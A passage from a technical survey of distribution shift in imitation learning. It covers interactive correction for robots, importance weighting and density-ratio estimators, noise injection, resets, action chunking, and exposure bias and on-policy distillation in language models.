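Other systems try to reduce the operator's work. SafeDAgger brings in the operator only when a learned classifier predicts trouble, and ThriftyDAgger does so only when a state looks novel or risky. The robot can then run without constant supervision, but it gets no label in a dangerous state that its detector misses. *RoboPrompt* (2026) replaces full takeovers with occasional steering hints. Over successive rounds on three real tasks, success rose while the number of hints fell or stayed about the same. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the operator's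 commands with the robot's instead of switching between them. It beat HG-DAgger by at least 30 percentage points on both real-world tasks and made data collection faster in a user study.

Switching control to the operator is hardest with robot hands. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) worked with hands that have 20 joints each. If the operator's fingers are in a different position from the robot's at takeover, the hand jerks, and the first recorded movements show the fingers realigning rather than how to recover from the mistake. Their system moves the robot back to a point up to five seconds earlier, shows the operator both poses to match, and blends the commands over two seconds. The corrections therefore start before the failure, but they leave out the worst states.

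After DAgger, Zhu and colleagues' policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each of three tasks out of five, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86%. The fourth task, passing a marker between hands, needed reinforcement learning as well as DAgger. In the fifth, rotating a marker within one hand, an operator couldn't take over because moving the fingers back doesn't return the marker to where it was. For that task, they went straight from demonstrations to reinforcement learning.

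## Reweighting the data or widening it

Without an expert to label the learner's states or take over the controls, an engineer can reweight the existing data to resemble the states of interest, collect data from a wider range of states, or make the learner act so that it drifts less.

### Weighting whole runs

Importance sampling applies the density-ratio identity to a log. To estimate the cost of a target policy $\pi$ from runs of a data policy $\rho$, we multiply each run's total cost by the ratio for that run, $w_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\rho(a_t\mid s_t)$, and average over the runs. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over all the logs $\rho$ might have produced, but for a long task it can be wrong on nearly every log collected in practice.

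Suppose there are two actions at every step. The target policy takes the first with probability 0.9, and the data policy tosses a fair coin. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average factor is 1, but the average squared factor is $\frac12(1.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 1.64$. Because the coin tosses are independent, the average squared weight after 100 steps is $1.64^{100} \approx 3\times10^{21}$. Bringing the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1 would take about $3\times10^{23}$ runs.

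This does not show up in a log of 1,000 runs. A run with 50 of each action has a weight of $0.36^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{-23}$. The target policy takes the first action at least 85 times in 96% of its runs, but the data policy does so only about once in four trillion runs. Without such a run, the log has only tiny weights, so the estimate is close to zero and its apparent variance is tiny too.

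*Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) compares this estimator with several alternatives. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This adds a bias that disappears as the log grows, but the estimate is often more stable because an enormous weight also increases the denominator. It fails differently in the coin example, where its estimate of how often the target policy takes the first action is near 66% instead of 90%. Among 1,000 runs, the highest number of first actions is typically about 66, and each extra first action multiplies the weight by 9, so a handful of runs dominate the estimate.

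The per-decision estimator uses the fact that a cost at step $t$ can't depend on later actions. It multiplies that cost only by the ratios up to step $t$:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_{1:t}^{i}\,c_t^{i}.$$

Precup and colleagues prove that per-decision weighting keeps the estimate unbiased. In the example, the weight on the tenth step's cost has a second moment of 141. But the weight on the last step's cost is the same as before, so the method helps most when the important costs come early.

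All of these estimators need the data policy's action probabilities, which nobody knows for a human driver. Precup and colleagues also propose tree backup, which doesn't need them and has no ratio that can grow very large. At each logged step, it combines the observed outcome of the action taken with stored value estimates for the other actions, weighting each by the target policy's probability. But the influence of a later outcome shrinks with each intervening step, so on long runs the result depends mostly on the stored estimates.

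### Weighting states instead

The product of ratios can be large even when the two policies visit the same states. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, give the example of states arranged in a circle, where one policy usually steps clockwise and the other usually steps anticlockwise, with the same probability. In the long run both policies spend the same time in every state, so each state's density ratio is 1 and the correct weight is just the ratio for the current action, however long the run.

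In general the state ratio $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_\rho(s)$ is unknown, but the log contains information about it. For a task that goes on indefinitely, the long-run state distribution must reproduce itself:

$$d_\pi(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Substituting $d_\pi = w\,d_\rho$ gives

$$w(s')\,d_\rho(s') = \sum_{s,a} d_\rho(s)\,\rho(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\;w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho(a\mid s)}.$$

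The weight $w(s')$ is the average of $w(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)/\rho(a\mid s)$ over the logged transitions that arrive at $s'$. Each weight depends on the weights of the states one step earlier, each multiplied by only one action ratio.

Learner B slips off the road with probability 0.01, and a logged driver slips with probability 0.001. Both always climb out of the ditch. A slip is the only way into the ditch, and B slips ten times as often from the road, so $w(\text{ditch}) = 10\,w(\text{road})$. The weights must average 1 over the log, which has about 0.1% of its steps in the ditch. We therefore get $w(\text{road}) = 0.991$ and $w(\text{ditch}) = 9.9$, the same ditch ratio as before, without running B.

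With camera images for states, a log rarely contains two transitions that arrive at the same $s'$, so there is nothing to average. Liu and colleagues get round this by multiplying by a test function $f$ and averaging over the entire log:

$$L(w,f) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\rho}\left[\left(w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho(a\mid s)} - w(s')\right)f(s')\right].$$

When $w$ is the true ratio, $L(w,f)$ is zero for every $f$. Training therefore chooses the $w$ that minimizes the largest deviation from zero over a set of test functions. It scales $w$ to average 1, because otherwise $w = 0$ would also make $L(w,f)$ zero for every $f$. If $f$ is the target policy's value function, $L(w,f)$ equals the error in the estimated average reward. The set of test functions therefore has to contain something close to the value function, which is what the engineer is trying to find.

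*DualDICE* (2019) removes the need to know the data policy's probabilities. For a task with discount factor $\gamma$, it solves

$$\min_\nu\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_D}\!\left[\big(\nu(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]\big)^2\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s_0,a_0)],$$

where $d_D$ is the distribution of the logged state-action pairs, and $a'$ and $a_0$ come from the target policy. To see what this does, call the expression inside the square $x(s,a)$. Then $\nu$ is the target policy's action-value function in a world where each step pays $x$, so the last term is the average of $x$ over the discounted distribution $d_\pi$. The objective becomes $\sum_{s,a}\left(\frac12 d_D x^2 - d_\pi x\right)$, and each term is smallest at $x = d_\pi/d_D$. The quantity inside the square is therefore the density ratio itself.

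The state-ratio methods can't make up for states missing from the log, since they divide by the log's distribution. Their estimates are also approximate in practice. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used DualDICE as a baseline and found that some of DualDICE's estimated ratios were negative, though true ratios can't be.

### Reweighting demonstrations

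Expert data can have correct labels and the wrong proportions, for instance when a camera records more often in one room than in another. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, developed a method called DrilDICE for this case. It doesn't know the right proportions, so it trains against the worst plausible ones:

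$$\min_\pi\ \max_{d}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}[\ell(s,\pi)] - \alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D).$$

Here $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert, and $D_f$ penalises distributions far from the data. The maximum covers only distributions that some policy could produce in this environment, because otherwise the worst case could put all its weight on a single difficult state.

In a grid world with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100, cloning scored 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. On the worst quarter of runs, they scored 55.3 and 80.2. The gap was larger on a simulated two-legged walker when half the data came from states near one chosen point. Cloning scored 22.9 there, DrilDICE 73.7, and a similar method without the restriction to achievable distributions 45.1. Across 30 continuous-control settings with skewed states,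 actions or time steps, DrilDICE had the highest average in 28, though each average comes from only five repetitions.

DrilDICE does not always succeed. On a simulated running robot, it raised the score from 72.7 to 77.1 when the data came mostly from early in each run, but from 2.4 to only 5.7 when the data came mostly from late in the run. A robot that hasn't learned to start running never reaches the later states that make up most of the second dataset.

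DrilDICE targets the expert's state distribution, while ALICE, the reweighting method of Spencer and colleagues, targets the learner's. The distributions DrilDICE allows for include the learner's, so DrilDICE may also help when the learner drifts, but only if it drifts into states the data already cover.

### Generating and training with different software

Importance weights are now routinely used in reinforcement learning of language models. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Usually one program, built for speed, generates the answers, and another computes the updates. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, a guide to the training library verl, explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters, because their numerical precision or code differs. The generating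 copy of the model may also be a few updates behind. In either case, the roll-in policy differs slightly from the policy being trained. According to Li, many implementations treat the training program's probabilities as the ones that produced the text, which can make training collapse.

The correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two probabilities, or each answer's contribution by the product of its ratios. In the product, small differences compound over a long answer. If the ratios are independent and typically 1% away from 1, the second moment of the product is 1.1 after 1,000 tokens and 2.7 after 10,000. At 5%, it is 12 after 1,000 tokens and $7\times10^{10}$ after 10,000.

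verl truncates the weights at 2 by default to limit their variance. A truncated weight $\min(w,c)$ has a second moment of at most $c$ for answers of any length, because its square never exceeds $c\,w$ and $w$ averages 1.

Truncating the weights biases the estimate. If the generator gives a token a probability of 1% and the training program gives it 3%, the correct weight is 3. With a cap of 2, the token counts as if its probability were 2%, so it loses a third of its contribution. In general, a cap of $c$ replaces the target probability $p$ with $\min(p, c\,q)$, where $q$ is the generator's probability, so only the tokens that the generator undersamples most lose weight.

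The bias is small if few weights reach the cap. In the coin example, though, nearly all of the probability under the policy being judged falls on runs whose weights exceed it. Truncating whole-run weights at 2 would remove the variance problem but turn a true average of 1 into about 0.000003.

Weighting tokens separately avoids multiplying their ratios but leaves another bias, even without a cap. A token's ratio corrects the choice of that token given the text so far, but not how often the generator produces that text, which is the state distribution. Li also describes rejection, which drops tokens or whole answers with ratios outside a chosen range, such as 0.5 to 2. This protects training from extreme cases by removing the text where the two programs differ most.

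### Adding noise to demonstrations

Reweighting the demonstrations can't help learner A if none of them include the ditch. One way to include it is to disturb the expert. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), a 2017 method from Laskey and others, adds random noise to the expert's commands during recording. The robot carries out the noisy command, but the dataset keeps the one the expert intended. The engineer tunes the noise to resemble the learner's errors.

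Suppose the noise knocks the expert's car off the road with probability 0.01 per step. The expert climbs out each time, so a 100-step demonstration contains about one ditch state, labelled with the right action. Ten demonstrations are usually enough to tell learner A from learner B. The largest ratio of A's state density to the data's falls from infinity to about 37.

Unlike DAgger, DART never lets a half-trained policy drive, and the expert drives as usual instead of labelling recordings afterwards. But DART's noise mostly produces states close to the expert's path, so the data won't cover the states a learner reaches if it takes a wrong turning and continues for a kilometre. If there is a cliff beside the road, the noise can send the car over it, and the recording won't show a recovery.

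### Starting from chosen states

With a simulator, imitation learning can restart the learner from states in the demonstrations, similar to Kakade and Langford's restarts. This is usually done in inverse reinforcement learning, which alternates between learning a cost function that is high on the learner's runs and low on the expert's, and training the policy to reduce that cost.

The second step can require a lot of exploration, as in Chen and Jiang's tree, where 30 choices lead to a billion leaves. But a learner that starts from the expert's last state has only one choice to learn. It can then start one state earlier, and so on, which splits the task into 30 small problems. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) credit Swamy and colleagues with showing in 2023 that expert resets reduce exploration exponentially in this way when the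 policy class contains the expert.

If the policy class doesn't contain the expert, the expert's states may be the wrong states to train on. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not get there by itself. Or it might reach an expert state and be unable to continue as the expert would.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ask when expert resets still work. With unlimited demonstrations, they prove that

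$$J(\bar\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le H\,\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $\bar\pi$ picks one of the policies from $n$ rounds at random, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the reinforcement learning step, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidate reward functions. The new quantity is $\varepsilon_\Pi$. It compares the improvement available from the best action in each expert state with the improvement available from the best single policy in the class, and takes the worst case over current policies and reward functions.

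Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $1/H$ by training longer makes the second term linear in $H$. The first term is linear only if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded, but $\varepsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$, so the growth can still be quadratic. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also point out that $\varepsilon_\Pi$ doesn't distinguish between recoverable mistakes and those no policy can recover from, such as going over a cliff.

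Their second result is that the usefulness of extra states depends on the largest density ratio between the best policy *in the class* and the policy that supplied those states. Clumsy demonstrations from the same robot can therefore be more useful for resets than perfect ones from a more capable body. In Ross and Bagnell's example of the two roads, the learner should practise on the long, safe road it can drive, even though the expert never uses it.

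In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze with a barrier across the expert's route. It learned to solve the maze when it was reset to states from the best achievable policy, but not when it was reset to the expert's states or to the normal start. On other simulated robots, whose limbs differed from the expert's, resets to the best achievable policy's states sped up learning, and resetting to the expert's poses was physically impossible. The weakness of these tests is that an engineer wouldn't have the best achievable policy to take reset states from. Old recordings of the same robot are a realistic substitute, but how well they work depends on how much of that policy's route they cover.

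### Committing to several actions at once

Nearly all recent robot policies use action chunking. The policy predicts the next $k$ actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. A common explanation for why this helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound. In a 100-step task with chunks of 10, it makes only 10 decisions.

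Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, show that making fewer decisions isn't what reduces the compounding of errors. They compare chunking with a delayed policy, which makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, one at every step, but bases each on an observation from $k$ steps earlier.

Their theorem covers deterministic systems in which a change in the state or action changes the next state by no more than the same amount, and policies that respond to changes in the state equally gently. Let $D_t$ be the distance between the learner's state and the expert's at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error on the expert's states. An ordinary learner acts on its current state, so its action is off by up to $\varepsilon + D_t$, and

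$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + (D_t + \varepsilon) = 2D_t + \varepsilon.$$

The distance can double at every step. A delayed learner acts on an older state that had drifted less:

$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + D_{t-k} + \varepsilon.$$

Over $k$ steps this adds at most $k$ times the earlier distance, apart from the $\varepsilon$ terms, so the distance grows by a factor of about $k+1$ instead of $2^k$. The same calculation applies to a chunk, whose actions all depend on the state where the chunk began. Both policies therefore have an excess cost of at most order $(k+1)^{H/k}\varepsilon$, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunking can't do better than this in the worst case. For 100 steps, the factor $(k+1)^{H/k}$ is about $10^{30}$ for an ordinary policy, $2.6\times10^{10}$ for $k = 10$ and 2,601 for $k = 50$.

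The improvement depends on predicting the expert's action well from an old observation. This is sometimes possible in the deterministic systems that the theorem covers, but not on a road with gusts of wind, because the observation predates the gust.

On the simulated benchmarks Libero-90 and Robomimic, Lazzati and colleagues measured these success rates, in percent, using the best chunk length or delay in each case:

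| Tasks | Ordinary policy | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay beats chunking on Libero-90 but falls well short on Tool Hang. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovers most of the difference. The researchers propose that a chunking policy learns to predict each action from many delays, and that combining these predictions works like averaging several models. Training several models and combining them raised Tool Hang to 87.6% and Transport to 41.5%, which supports this explanation.

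On three tasks with a real robot arm at 15 to 20 actions per second, a fixed delay helped but generally didn't match chunking, while random delays did as well or better. At 50 to 60 actions per second, delayed policies couldn't replace chunking unless they issued actions in groups of five.

### How much compounding error explains

Besides helping with drift, chunking helps with non-Markovian experts, whose actions depend on the past as well as the current state. For example, a person opening a drawer may pause at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may wait too long or pull too soon. Chunking helps because a single chunk can contain the whole pause.

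Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tried to separate this effect from compounding error. Their policies saw two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. With human demonstrations, the policies performed best on all four simulated tasks when they carried out an intermediate number of actions. With demonstrations from a programmed expert that had no memory, carrying out one action at a time was best. The researchers then gave the programmed expert human-like pauses and repeated alignment movements on a furniture assembly task, and an intermediate number was best again.

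They also tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. With 100 demonstrations from the memoryless expert, carrying out four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that drift mattered. With 200 or more demonstrations, adding data changed the best number of actions only slightly. Three rounds of human-gated DAgger also changed that number slightly for the memoryless expert, but not noticeably for the expert with pauses.

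Zeng and colleagues conclude that the expert's use of memory matters much more than compounding error once there is a moderate amount of data. But their evidence comes from one task and concerns the best number of actions to carry out. Drift could cause many of the failures without changing that number much.

The result seems to conflict with a finding by Lazzati and colleagues. Across the Libero-90 tasks, they found little correlation between how non-Markovian the demonstrations were and how much chunking helped. The amount of data may explain the difference. Libero has only 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues still saw a clear effect of compounding error with 100.

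If missing memory is the problem, a longer history should reduce the need for chunks. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag, with 20 trials per setting:

| Frames the policy sees | Actions before it looks again | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
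| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

With eight frames, observing again after a shorter interval works better on both tasks. The best long-history policy also beats the best short-history one, but with only 20 trials, those margins could be due to chance. Twelve frames did worse than eight at the shortest interval. With a longer history, the policy has to learn to handle more kinds of input from the same demonstrations, and in its own runs that history consists of states it produced itself.

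## Language models: written prefixes and generated prefixes

A robot policy that reads its own recent history is partly reading the results of its earlier decisions. When a language model writes an answer, everything it reads after the prompt is a result of its earlier decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far (the prefix), the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the prefix. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) sets out this correspondence and shows that teacher forcing, the usual training method, is behaviour cloning with log loss. In teacher forcing, the model reads the start of a human-written text, predicts the next token, and then reads the true next token whatever it predicted. Human writers are therefore the roll-in policy during training, but the model supplies its own prefixes when it writes by itself.

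Text differs from driving in two important ways. An engineer can run any model from any prefix without risk, so an expert model can easily comment on the states a learner visits. But a wrong token stays in the input for the rest of the run, and density ratios for prefixes can be as large as those for whole runs.

### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

In 2016 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias as the mismatch between training on true prefixes and generating from the model's own prefixes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a remedy in which training starts with true prefixes and gradually replaces more of their tokens with ones the model has generated. The method improved results on several tasks and contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

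Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling optimises the wrong objective. Suppose half the training texts are AA and half are BB. Ordinary training teaches the model to repeat the first letter. Scheduled sampling sometimes replaces the first letter with one sampled from the model but keeps the original second letter as the target. If the text is AA and the model samples B, it learns to follow B with A. After a replacement, the target is therefore equally likely to be A or B, whichever letter the model sampled.

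If scheduled sampling replaces half of the first letters during training, the best prediction under its objective repeats the letter with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. A perfectly trained model then writes AB or BA a quarter of the time, though neither occurs in the data. If training replaces every first letter, the model learns to ignore the first letter. DAgger would avoid this problem because its expert gives a new label for the new state, whereas scheduled sampling has no expert and pairs the new state with the label from the original sequence.

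Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may still have worked in practice because training stopped before it reached the objective's optimum. He also offers a different explanation for poor generated text. Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, where $P$ is the distribution of real text and $Q$ the model's. This heavily penalises a model for missing anything that people write, but only lightly for adding things they wouldn't. If the goal is realistic text, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is more suitable, since it penalises text that is improbable under $P$. However, computing it requires the probability of the model's text under $P$, which a collection of documents doesn't provide.

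Arora and colleagues tried to measure how much errors accumulate. They used the small GPT-2 model, with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles standing in for the expert, and generated up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts. They compared the total loss on the model's own prefixes with the loss they would expect if errors didn't accumulate, which is the average loss on the expert's prefixes times the length.

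| How the model chose tokens | Loss above the no-accumulation level | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search (keeps the five most probable texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling from the model's probabilities | 39% | 0.19 |

They describe the growth as nearly quadratic, which is accurate for its shape but makes the effect sound larger than it was. Fully quadratic growth, as in $H^2\varepsilon$, would multiply the loss by several hundred at this length, but the measured factor was about 1.6. (The $H^2\varepsilon$ limit doesn't strictly apply, because log loss has no maximum.) Perplexity, the standard test of a language model, doesn't capture this accumulation because it is computed only on true prefixes. The table also shows that the rule for choosing tokens is part of the roll-in policy, since the same network produces different states under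 different rules.

### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, write the two main kinds as

$$L_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \underbrace{d_{\pi_T}}_{\text{teacher's prefixes}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right], \qquad L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \underbrace{d_{\pi_S}}_{\text{student's prefixes}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right],$$

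where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written text is a version of $L_{\text{off}}$. As *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows, replacing the teacher's full set of probabilities with the one token it actually wrote, and dropping a term that doesn't depend on the student, gives the usual log loss.

In on-policy distillation the student writes an answer and the teacher then scores every token, which takes a single pass through the finished text. A common version uses only the tokens the student wrote. The score of token $y_t$ is

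$$r_t = \log\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t) - \log\pi_S(y_t\mid s_t),$$

and training minimises $-\sum_t r_t\log\pi_S(y_t\mid s_t)$ while treating $r_t$ as a constant. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 1.1 and the token becomes more likely.

The sum of $L_{\text{on}}$ over all tokens equals the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole texts. This is the direction of KL divergence Huszár wanted, and the teacher now supplies the missing probabilities. The usual update doesn't follow the exact gradient of this sum, though. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive that gradient in *ADWIN*, and in it each token's update also depends on the scores of all later tokens. The usual update keeps only the token's own score,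 so it ignores how a choice changes the prefixes that follow, much as *Trust Region Policy Optimization* ignores changes in state frequencies.

The sum for $L_{\text{off}}$ is also a divergence between whole texts, but in the other direction. By Pinsker's inequality, if either sum is 0.02, the two models' rates of correct answers differ by at most 10 percentage points. A student that can match the teacher almost perfectly can therefore learn from either model's text. The choice of roll-in matters when a large mismatch remains because the student is too small, there is too little data, or the teacher is unreliable.

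### Learning from an expert that makes mistakes

For an expert that the policy class contains, behaviour cloning with log loss is already as good as any interactive method in the worst case. Yet on-policy distillation often beats fine-tuning on teacher text, even when teacher and student share an architecture. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer an explanation based on noisy experts. Their learner wants to match a good expert $\pi^*$ but has access only to

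$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

which follows a noise policy $\nu$ with probability $\eta$ at every step. The noise might represent typos in human text or occasional slips by a large model.

An offline learner gets complete runs of the noisy expert. If the clean expert is deterministic and noise always causes a mistake, a run has no mistakes with probability $(1-\eta)^H$. With 20% noise, that is about one run in 1,000 for 31 steps and one in five billion for 100 steps. The data therefore contain hardly any of the later states that the clean expert visits, and the largest density ratio of the clean expert to the noisy one grows exponentially with task length.

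Sriraman and colleagues prove that a learner that knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$ can achieve

$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \lesssim \frac{(1+\eta\kappa)\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}\,n}$$

from $n$ runs with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\kappa$ limits how far the noise can exceed the candidate policies' own probabilities for an action they might take, and it can be set to 1 when those policies are deterministic. They also prove that no offline method can avoid the exponential dependence on $H$ in the worst case. The exponent is harmless while $\eta$ is well below $1/H$, since most runs are then clean.

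An online learner runs its own policy and asks the noisy expert what it would do in each state. The expert's answer may be wrong, but the learner doesn't carry it out, so a wrong answer at step 3 doesn't affect the state at step 4. Each answer is still clean with probability $1-\eta$, however long the run. To compare the two policies, let $\hat\pi$ write the text and record a separate answer at each prefix, first from the noisy expert and then from $\hat\pi$ with the same noise added. If $D_{\text{aug}}$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of records, then

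$$D_H^2(P_{\hat\pi}, P_{\pi^*}) \lesssim \frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^2}\,D_{\text{aug}}.$$

The exponential factor has disappeared. If nothing limits $\kappa$, a weaker bound still holds, proportional to $\sqrt{H\,D_{\text{aug}}}/(1-\eta)$.

Their algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every candidate policy. In each round, a mixture of the candidates acts, the noisy expert labels the states, and NAIL shifts weight toward the candidates that gave those labels higher probability. The expected squared distance after $n$ rounds is at most of order $\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$. With 1,000 candidates, 20% noise and a target of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the offline bound requires about 530 billion runs for 100 steps and the online bound about 11 million. For 31 steps, the offline bound requires about 110,000 runs and the online bound about a million, so the exponential term makes the offline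 bound larger only for longer texts.

A second algorithm removes the dependence on length for a deterministic expert, even if the learner doesn't know the noise. It assumes that $\eta$ is at most $\alpha$, that no action has a probability above $\rho$ under the noise, and that $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$. The correct action then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ and any wrong action at most $\alpha\rho$, so the correct action is the expert's most likely answer. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the same target takes about 110 rounds at any length, again ignoring constants.

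The first experiment used small models trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. The expert was almost perfect until the researchers corrupted each token with probability 0.2. After its first error, every later token was also random. With this corrupted expert, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Models fine-tuned on the expert's text learned nothing, and neither did models trained with standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. With the uncorrupted expert, the fine-tuned models learned fastest.

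Letting the student write the text was therefore not enough. In the experiments, the main difference between NAIL and standard on-policy distillation is that NAIL's student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling. A student that imitates a noisy expert and samples will soon write an error, and after that this expert's labels are pure noise. Choosing the most probable token keeps more prefixes free of errors, and the researchers also ran the finished student this way.

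The second test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student from Google's Gemma 3 family. The teacher solved 59.9% of problems when sampling at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where improbable tokens become far more likely. At temperature 1, all the on-policy methods clearly beat fine-tuning. At temperature 4, only one version of NAIL learned to solve any problems. This result doesn't directly test the theorem, which assumes a fixed mixture rather than a high temperature, but it suggests that the idea applies more widely.

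### The teacher's advice on the student's text

The theorems assume that the expert is equally reliable in every state. A real teacher may also write worse continuations after a bad prefix, because its training data included few texts with similar errors. Wang and colleagues call this "reversed exposure bias". They observe that the teacher consistently gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is only weak evidence that the teacher's guidance is poor, because tokens sampled from the student always have a higher average log probability under the student than under any different model, however good that model is.

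Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation*. They had the teacher complete two partial answers to the same question, one written by the student and one by the teacher, and graded both completions with a model that scores reasoning. As training went on, the completion of the student's text more often got a clearly lower grade than the completion of the teacher's, reaching about 24% of questions by the end. Liang and colleagues found that the teacher's next-token probabilities became more spread out later in the student's answers.

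A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily give a student better guidance. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) took one correct and one incorrect answer from a small student for each of 500 questions. It counted a teacher's signal as misleading if it made tokens in a correct answer less likely or tokens in an incorrect answer more likely. The misleading share was 30.6% with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion one and 50.6% with a 235-billion one. But half the answers were correct, so a teacher that lowered the probability of every token would score 50%, and the largest teacher may just write very differently from the student. A wrong answer can also contain many good tokens, so a signal that makes them more likely isn't always misleading.

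Other results suggest that a teacher's ability to solve the problems can be a poor guide to how much it helps its student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) found that a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its student even on training problems that the teacher always got wrong. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help, even on problems it always got right. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that its strongest teacher was the least effective. A better predictor was whether a teacher gave higher probabilities to tokens in the student's correct answers than to tokens in the student's wrong answers.

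In principle, on-policy distillation can reach its goal even if the teacher continues bad prefixes poorly. By the performance difference lemma, a student that matched the teacher in every state it visited would perform exactly as well as the teacher, and it would write bad prefixes no more often. The problem comes earlier in training, when the student still writes many bad prefixes and learns from whatever the teacher would write after them.

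Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by stopping the student when the teacher assigns too low a probability to a reasoning step, going back to the last sound step, and letting the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction, which improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) trains the teacher instead. It cuts off the student's answers at random points, uses reinforcement learning to improve the teacher's continuations, and then runs ordinary on-policy distillation with the improved teacher.

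### Old text from the student

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, tested whether the student's text has to be regenerated during training. Their method, Semi-OPD, collects one answer per question from the student before training and reuses these answers throughout. The loss has the same form as in on-policy distillation, and the scores still change with the student's probabilities. But the prefixes come from the initial student $\pi_0$, so the roll-in distribution is $d_{\pi_0}$ instead of $d_{\pi_S}$.

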